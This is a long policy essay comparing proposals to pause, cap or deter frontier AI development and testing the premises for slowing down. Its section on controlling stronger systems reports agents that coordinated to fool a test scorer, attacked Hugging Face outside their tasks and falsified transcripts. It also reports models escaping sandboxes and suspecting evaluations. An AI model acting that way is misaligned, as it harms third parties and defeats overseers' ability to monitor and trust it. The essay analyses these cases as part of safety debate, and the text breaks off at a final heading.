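The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, would rather steer development than halt it. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of a policy called Plan A. Lifland wrote it with five others, including former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict that anyone will adopt it. In the scenario, the American government chooses wisely throughout, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The deal delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

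Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal between the United States and China in 2029. Both countries would declare their compute, and the world would stop all new training while the two worked out detailed rules, though people could still use existing models. The two countries would also take joint control of the supply of new chips, then move nearly all chips, old and new, into licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. Some of the monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

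Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability cap that the two governments raise together. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still build the models and sell their services, and people everywhere can use them. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the cap, when the systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They then put millions or even billions of copies of these systems to work on alignment and other problems, including disease. The systems need not be fully trustworthy, because they work inside sealed data centres, monitored by people and other AIs.

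Around 2040, once the governments are very certain that the AI is aligned, they give it final authority over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten explains that the timeline is this fast partly for the sake of the story, and that if the AI said it needed until 2100 to be sure, people should wait until then. The cap therefore lasts until the governments are sure of the AI's alignment, and 2040 is a guess at when that will happen.

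Plan A has two other distinctive features. Companies must publish their AI research, but not the weights of their best models, because a secret project could use them. Each side also places its new compute where the other could seize it. In the scenario, China builds data centres in Canada and the United States builds them in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move on the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips before they arrived. The same would happen at the American sites, so neither country could use the new chips to race ahead. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It depends on each government being willing to destroy some of its most valuable property within hours, and on the host countries accepting the risk of a foreign raid.

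### Why not stop for good

The AI Futures Project calls a complete and permanent pause "Plan S" and rejects it mainly because it expects any such agreement to fail eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades until they were suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. If a ban on AI ended the same way and nobody had made use of the years it lasted, the race would resume where it stopped.

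Cheating also becomes more dangerous with time. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need a little over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so a pause much longer than that might leave whoever broke it in control of the future. Better methods would also keep reducing the compute required, until an ordinary university's computers were enough. Astral Codex Ten adds an argument that is not in the main scenario. AI might help prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, so a longer pause would leave people exposed to those risks for longer.

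The argument that treaties fail also counts against Plan A. One of the plan's authors estimates a roughly 35 to 40% chance that a slowdown deal would break down or lose much of its effect within five years. If the risk stayed at that level, a deal made in 2029 would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting until 2040. The AI Futures Project can reply that even a deal that failed in 2036 would have produced some years of alignment research by very capable AI. But the world would then also have very capable AI, and possibly the chips to improve it quickly, neither of which Plan S would have created.

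In practice, the two plans are more alike than their names suggest. The version of Plan S that the same author finds most attractive would halt capability gains for at least three to five years, then let development continue more slowly than in Plan A. In the comments on the announcement, an author from the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". One reader preferred a variant of Plan A that heavily restricts the supply of compute but not algorithms, which he thought could provide 15 to 30 more years in many cases.

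### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Unlike these plans, *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, relies on deterrence instead of an agreement between governments. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project by covert cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Since every state can foresee this, they reason, none should make the bid. The idea is called "mutual assured AI malfunction", a deliberate reference to nuclear mutually assured destruction, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe it as an analogue of that doctrine in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

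Under the strategy, states would also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. The argument for the threat itself is that it requires neither trust nor a signed agreement. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three wrote that a nation on the verge of superintelligence would be a national security emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage "rather than cede power". They believe the AI powers are already in this situation. This is a plausible description of how governments would behave, but a less convincing way to keep the peace.

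The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because of timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The state must guess what is happening inside a data centre, where a decisive training run may look much like an ordinary one, so it could attack a harmless project or wait until it is too late to act. The strategy also draws no written line between a normal AI programme and an aggressive bid for dominance, so each side has to guess what the other will tolerate. Even a state that stays well within what its rivals tolerate could build AI that nobody can control, since rivals react to the threat of domination and may not notice poor alignment.

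A country whose data centres were attacked might also retaliate with a similar strike or something worse. The threat of attack gives governments good reason to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make the threat less effective. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

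By November 2026 Hendrycks had gone beyond deterrence and called for a pause in frontier training, during a DealBook conference panel on advanced AI described in Constantin (2026), *DealBook AGI panel*. Max Hodak, who runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, replied that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". OpenAI's leaders had made much the same objection in 2023. The strength of the objection depends on how the ban is designed. Under the draft treaty, officials would monitor clusters of more than 16 chips and some thousands of researchers, which would be intrusive for those people but would hardly affect anyone else. Hodak's objection is stronger if a ban doesn't restrict research. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that consumer computers would then eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could monitor them.

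A pause is partly compatible with Hendrycks's earlier strategy, because the threat of sabotage could help enforce one. But it goes well beyond a plan under which countries keep building up their AI and fear alone keeps them from going too far.

### Keeping the options open

RAND, a large American policy research organisation, proposes a strategy called "Freedom of Action". Because the American government does not know how soon AI will become dangerous or whether China would cooperate, the strategy would have it invest now in keeping several options open. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter (*Import AI 473*) that the strategy aims to secure American geopolitical advantage while making sure that humanity survives the transition to superintelligence with its agency intact.

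The proposed courses of action for the United States fall into seven types. Three assume that people can live alongside advanced AI. The country could lead and suppress everyone else, build superintelligence jointly with China and others, or rely on informal coordination and prepare for accidents. Three more are meant to prevent dangerous AI or help people survive it. The country could seek a verified global moratorium, halt its own frontier development and destroy foreign programmes if necessary, or, as a last resort, build hardened settlements where some people might survive. The seventh is acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe.

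Clark lists five uncertainties that should decide between them:

- how close the danger is;
- whether people and AI can coexist in a stable way;
- whether countries can restrain themselves by agreement;
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead;
- whether anyone can suppress another country's AI programme.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal depends on a threat of sabotage, which is not credible if sabotage would not work. If countries cannot agree on restraint, a moratorium would have to rely on coercion.

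The strategy would not restrain anyone for now. The government would spend money on safety research, ways to monitor AI systems and data centres at home and abroad, tools to verify a future agreement, modernising its security agencies, and crisis planning. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had asked for much of this in July. Clark thinks actual American policy is closest to acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

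Governments lose some options by waiting. Each year, more chips spread around the world and methods improve, and Scher and colleagues fear that governments may start building secret sites. A moratorium that inspectors could check in 2026 may be impossible to check in 2030. A government that waits for better evidence without stopping its companies has chosen continued development for now. Waiting is easier to defend if verification tools arrive early, because the government could then adopt a moratorium later with less difficulty.

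Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

### Where the proposals conflict

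| Proposal | What it restrains | Whom it binds | What starts it | How long it lasts | What ends it, and who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | Bids for dominance through AI | Any state that fears sabotage | A project that alarms a rival | As long as the threat is credible | No condition; each rival judges for itself |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence only | Everyone | Adoption of the ban | No end date | Scientific consensus and public support; no judge |
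| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs, chips, some research | Members, and outsiders through pressure | Entry into force, perhaps by stages | Possibly decades | Proven alignment and other terms still open; the United States and China, each with a veto |
| Plan A, July 2026 | Capability, under a cap that rises and then holds | The United States and China, then other countries | A deal, in 2029 in the scenario | About 11 years in the scenario | Near-certainty that AI is aligned; the participating governments |
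| "Freedom of Action", 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody | None | None | A later choice by the American government |

Two groups that share the same fear disagree most deeply over whether to build AI as capable as the best human experts. The AI Futures Project wants to build it so that it can do most of the work on alignment. Scher and colleagues call counting on this "an irresponsible gamble", because the first such systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and systems weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem. Whether to prefer Plan A or the draft treaty therefore depends largely on whether guards and sealed data centres can contain AI of that level, which nobody has yet had to do.

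The draft treaty would also suppress dangerous research, whereas Plan A would publish it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers who share their ideas will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controlling data centres useless. Another answered that Plan A does try to slow such discoveries. A third warned that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an efficient method, each could run a superintelligence without the other finding out. One Plan A author was open to stricter limits if the political will appeared, but thought that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. The better choice depends on how likely a sudden breakthrough is. If progress mostly comes from more compute, publication adds little risk and makes cheating easier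 to notice.

The draft treaty would let its members limit chip production, while Plan A would build many more data centres. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts that building more makes sense only if rapid progress has large benefits, verification works and the two sides really would destroy their compute. As the legal stock of chips grows, a secret project falls further behind it, which favours Plan A. But Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters as well as their share. In a country with the equivalent of ten million H100s, the hidden 1.5% would be 150,000, enough to train another Grok 4 in a little over three months if the owner could run them together unnoticed.

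Several of the plans provide for sabotage, but in incompatible ways. The draft treaty gathers chips into declared sites, partly so that other members can disable them if a country breaks the rules. Plan A deliberately puts chips within the rival's reach. Without an agreement, the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to hide and disperse their compute. If a country does this for five years, it will be much harder for it to join a later treaty and for its rivals to check its compliance.

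The proposals take opposite approaches to the American lead in AI. RAND's strategy and *Superintelligence Strategy* both aim to strengthen the United States against its competitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead, and under Plan A dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects China to agree partly because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. An American government that puts its own advantage first would see that tie as a drawback of the agreement.

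## The argument for slowing down and the objections to each premise

Most of these plans assume that slowing down would be worth what it costs. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. AI is speeding up AI research so much that capabilities may grow faster than people can oversee them.
2. Present methods cannot reliably align or monitor systems much stronger than today's.
3. Extra time would reduce the danger.
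4. The reduction in danger is worth more than the delay costs.

If all four premises are true, developers should slow down, provided there is an acceptable way to make all of them do it. The argument does not determine whether the slowdown should be a pause, pacing or a capability cap.

Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving and how today's models behave. They can only forecast what much stronger models would do, and they must rely almost entirely on judgement to estimate how much an extra year would improve safety. Weighing that improvement against the drawbacks of delay also requires a moral view about whose lives count. Someone who is 80% sure of each of these four premises should be only about 41% sure that all four are true, if their doubts are unrelated. That may still be enough to justify slowing down, since people insure against far less likely disasters.

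### Whether AI research is outrunning oversight

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small METR team had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

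*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The estimate depends a good deal on method. Other analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR has two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

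The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably did more to start it in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can see the acceleration in the index but have to trust METR's judgment about its cause.

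There are some reasons for that trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and the result surprised people close to METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group that works with METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

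If AI caused a doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by how efficiently its training methods use that compute. Since compute grew no faster than before, the whole speedup had to come from better methods. If methods had previously provided half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

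Better methods come from researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of their product, so doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times, if compute stays fixed. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and staff at the company informally report about twelve times. If the process compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

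This calculation shows how much help from AI a doubling would require, but not that AI provides that much. Anyone who finds a tenfold gain unbelievable has reason to suspect that AI caused less of the doubling than METR thinks. The staff reports support Cotra's figure, but people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them, especially if it lets them do things they would never have bothered to do without it.

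Bottlenecks could also slow the process down. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose people must still do a fifth of the work, and nothing else can proceed while they do it. Even if AI did the other four fifths instantly, the whole project would be only five times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is important, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

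Another doubt concerns the kind of work METR measured. A computer can mark a well-specified task, such as making a program run faster, more easily than it can mark the choice of a research direction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. METR itself says that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

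Better tests might resolve this, but models are nearing the limits of the existing ones. Anthropic reported in June that one of its models could work for at least 16 hours on long tasks, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. By late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure.

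By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that its own research had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

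Google DeepMind may be at an earlier stage than Anthropic, or its index may not measure what Kavukcuoglu had in mind. AI writes most of the code at both companies, so its share of the code is a poor guide to the speed of research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues found observers similarly divided. Some expect full automation followed by rapid acceleration, while others see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software.

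In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it at over 50% and Erdil at 10 to 20%. They mainly disagree about whether AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed stock of compute and data. If each model finds much more efficient methods for training the next, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in this, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and he expects present weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than a person, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

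Even Erdil's estimate is alarming if the result would be AI that nobody can control. The two agreed that society needs a plan in either case, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The case for a pause does not depend on acceleration alone, and a person's view of the other premises can matter more than the difference between estimates of 20% and 50%.

Fast progress is also worrying because the people overseeing it may not be able to keep up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress,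 citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The company may therefore have recognised the acceleration months late. One delay is limited evidence, but a similar delay would have worse consequences if progress were several times as fast.

### Whether present methods could control much stronger systems

The most revealing failure so far is the July 2026 incident that alarmed Amodei, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

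On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment. But some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed one another's activity in a shared store of software and left messages there. About 1,200 agents joined in. They ran large collective projects to fool the automated scorer, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

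About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. They already knew how to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of those the investigators evaluated. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, about a week after most of the activity had stopped.

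This could be seen as an engineering mistake. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, had given some of them tasks they could not do honestly, and was running an internal model it described as "highly persistent". A properly sealed environment would have prevented this attack. OpenAI has since planned improvements to containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

Several safeguards failed together, which weakens that view. The agents got around the barriers, no monitor stopped them for days, and their training had not made them unwilling to harm a third party. METR and Redwood Research later reported weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had trouble with oversight,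 because there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

Newer models behave better in tests. Anthropic places its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and records how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, and its November 2026 successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). Critics of present methods need to take this twelvefold fall seriously.

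But the newer model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, developers can learn little from its good results about how it will behave when it doesn't suspect one. A 3.1% failure rate would also mean 310 failures in every 10,000 attempts, though real barriers should be stronger than those in the test.

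In the 2023 debate on pausing, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the more hopeful argument that alignment was already going well. People raise children and train animals without seeing inside their brains, whereas developers can read and change every number in a neural network, and training automatically adjusts the numbers that lead to bad results. A secret plan that does not improve the model's score should therefore tend to disappear. Belrose expected models' good behaviour in training to carry over to new situations.

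However, developers can read the numbers without understanding them, and training removes only what their measure of success penalises. A disposition to get a high score by any available means might survive training, because it often raises the score. The July agents behaved much as if they had this disposition, although the investigators did not trace the behaviour to its origin in training. Belrose could fairly answer that developers can see such failures and try to correct them, as the fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests.

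Nobody can test a model much stronger than any that exists, so this premise depends on judgement. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK institute, believes there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. Irving (2026) does not claim the figure is precise, and writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that several fundamental disputes about AI will probably remain open until it is too late to change course. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice, given that future ones might greatly outnumber humans and be far more capable.

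The premise is that present methods are not reliable enough for much stronger systems, which does not require a figure close to Irving's 50%. Pachocki and Amodei both accept this premise, though denying it would be more convenient for their companies.

### Whether extra time would reduce the risk

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, because they misbehave in ways that resemble the dangers people worry about.

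Belrose had made a similar observation in 2023 and used it against pausing. Alignment researchers make progress by trying a method, seeing how it fails and correcting it. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 was released in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study. In Belrose's view, the theories they produced did little good and may have misled people. Belrose also argued that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, so halting either would hold back the other. The methods that made chatbots follow instructions, for example, also made them more useful.

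The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people worked on alignment before 2020 and they might have achieved little even with better models. Belrose's main point is also weaker now, because researchers who stopped at today's frontier would have models that conspire, falsify records and suspect they are being tested. That should give them enough to study for some time.

The objection is still partly right. A method that works on today's models may fail on much stronger ones, and researchers cannot find that out without building them. This matters more the longer a pause lasts. It is a reason to prefer pacing, or a cap that rises in steps, over a long halt. It also supports the AI Futures Project's case, against Scher and colleagues, for building AI at the level of human experts. Scher and colleagues would reply that a failed experiment on a strong enough system might leave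 no chance to run another.

Belrose also feared that safety research would need government approval because it might advance capabilities, and that this requirement would slow the research. The danger is greater under the draft treaty, which restricts some kinds of research, than under a rule that covers only large training runs. Progress could also jump when a pause ended, which would offset some of the pause's benefit.

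Extra time helps only if people use it well. Hendrycks would want AI companies to spend an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs making their models more reliable and secure, closing the loopholes that let users bypass safeguards, and helping to patch critical infrastructure (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). None of this work depends on a breakthrough in alignment. Amodei adds that the public would have longer to decide how society should use AI, which would be valuable even if alignment research stalled.

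Outsiders know little about how companies would divide their effort between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic has moved researchers to safety work, but nobody outside the company can say how much of an extra year's effort would go to it.

No one has measured how much a year of alignment research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The closest thing to a measurement is the improvement in sandbox tests from one Mythos model to the next. Developers achieved that improvement while capabilities were advancing, so they did not need a pause for it. But if alignment researchers can achieve that much in a short time, more time before the next big advance should help a lot. Amodei's belief that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk is still a guess,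 though a reasonable one from someone with unusual access to the evidence.

### Whether the reduction in risk is worth the delay

The most careful case that delay is harmful comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The patient's condition stands for ordinary human mortality, which superintelligence might cure.

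The basic calculation counts only people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. If the probability that it kills everyone instead is *p*, building it gives each person an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below about 97%. This threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, building it would increase life expectancy only if *p* were below one in three.

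It also compares building superintelligence at once with never building it, whereas a pause only postpones it. A rough calculation on similar terms shows how much a pause would have to improve the chance of survival to justify the delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Those who died during a pause would lose the chance of a very long life. To make up for that loss, a year's delay would have to raise the chance of surviving superintelligence by about 0.75% of its present value. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, it would have to fall to about 19.4%. If the risk is only 2%, removing it altogether would justify waiting less than three years.

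On these figures, Bostrom's reasoning is compatible with the year or two of delay that Amodei wants, as long as Amodei is roughly right about what the time would achieve. It is a strong argument against a prohibition that lasts for decades while safety research makes little progress. In Bostrom's more detailed models, where safety can improve over time, the best strategy is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles the "surgical pause" of the 2023 debate and likewise depends on good timing. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

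The choice of whom to count matters more than any of these numbers. Giving extra weight to people who are worst off, such as the old and the sick, favours going faster. Counting future generations favours going slower, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that on a utilitarian view which counts them equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Experiments cannot settle this disagreement. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. The Future of Life Institute's demand for public support is one response to that problem.

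People would also lose more immediate, ordinary benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly increase economic growth. He says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A patient in that position could die because of a two-year delay.

How much a pause would harm such patients depends on what it stops. Hendrycks would exempt specialised models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would let companies keep selling access to existing models. He also says that the leading laboratories other than Google have few people working on healthcare, and some have one or none, because their revenue comes from coding. That weakens the claim that companies are racing to save lives. But Hendrycks does not fully answer Amodei, because exempting specialised models will not preserve the big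 medical advances if they come from general-purpose AI that does the work of many scientists.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not argue for delay, but they suggest a different reason why it might do little harm. They think the speed at which AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If so, hospitals and businesses will need years to make use of the models they already have, and would lose less from a pause at the frontier than they would if Amodei's hopes were right. The same view makes the danger seem less urgent, so it implies that slowing down would have smaller benefits as well as smaller drawbacks.

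A pause would restrict everyone's freedom to some extent. Hodak warned of a surveillance state, but this objection is weaker against Hendrycks's version of a pause, which covers only the biggest training runs, in a limited number of large data centres. Belrose had a broader fear that a global authority strong enough to impose a pause might become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who believes that AI poses only a small risk could reasonably refuse to accept even a small chance of such a tyranny.

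Unrestrained development concentrates power as well. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and can run them with perhaps 10,000 times the compute of an ordinary user. If those models take over AI research, a few executives could gain control of systems that no parliament has examined. A treaty body would at least answer to several governments, though whether that makes it safer depends on its powers and how easily its members could dissolve it. A monitoring agency that inspects data centres would have far less power than a world government.

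Belrose also objected that a pause in only some countries would push AI development into the others. Developers in the pausing countries could secretly rent chips abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs where there was no pause. Governments there would try to attract them to get ahead. The pausing countries would then have to resume before the others caught up, whatever the state of their safety research. These are good reasons to doubt a unilateral pause, but they apply less to a conditional pause, which would end or never begin if important rivals stayed out. The objections would still apply to countries outside the agreement. Fear of such rivals is one of the main reasons companies and governments hesitate to slow down.

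The argument for slowing down also depends on how delay compares with other ways of reducing the danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour reforming institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society could withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks and recover from accidents whether or not AI development slowed. Its defences would also work against existing models, which a pause on training would not remove from use.

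Resilience is a better answer to misuse and accidents than to a loss of control. If AI systems could outmanoeuvre the people running the defences, stronger institutions might not be enough. Reform is also slow, and some people who want a pause expect there to be little time for it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in November that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz thinks a loss of control in 2027 is unlikely but realistic, and warns against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year. If Christiano is right, governments would need a slowdown to have time for the reforms, though on Erdil's median date of 2040 they could carry out many of them without one.

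## Does a pause only postpone the danger?

People who call for a pause expect frontier development to resume, unlike those who call for a prohibition. Critics object to this for different and partly conflicting reasons. Some say the same danger will return in a few years. Others expect it to be worse by then, because chips and know-how will accumulate during the pause. Some doubt that anyone could tell when it is safe to resume, or would have the authority to decide. People who want superintelligence never to exist think that calling for a pause means accepting that it eventually will. Some who want its benefits fear that a temporary pause will become permanent.

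### The same danger a few years later

In June 2026, Anthropic argued for having the option to pause. Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, responded in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, asking "a pause toward what, exactly?" Hahn points out that alignment is unsolved, that tools for seeing inside models are immature, and that no international body exists to oversee models. If none of this has to change before development resumes, Hahn argues, the pause is "merely a deferral".

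An agreement can also collapse before anyone is ready, as the START treaties eventually did. Astral Codex Ten adds that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48% chance that its own proposed deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, as Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. One Plan A author puts the chance at 35 to 40% for the first five years. Together, these estimates imply that a deal that survived the first five years would have a 13 to 20% chance of failing in the next five. That risk is lower than in the first five years, but any safety research planned for the later years might still never happen.

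If a treaty collapsed, the results of alignment research would remain, as would the inspectors' equipment and experience. Even if nobody learned anything during the pause, people would have a few more years of ordinary life before facing the same risk, though the benefits of AI would be delayed for just as long. Hahn's objection is therefore decisive only against a pause in which nothing useful happens. But chips and training methods would also outlast the treaty, which makes the objection harder to answer.

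### Overhang and a faster restart

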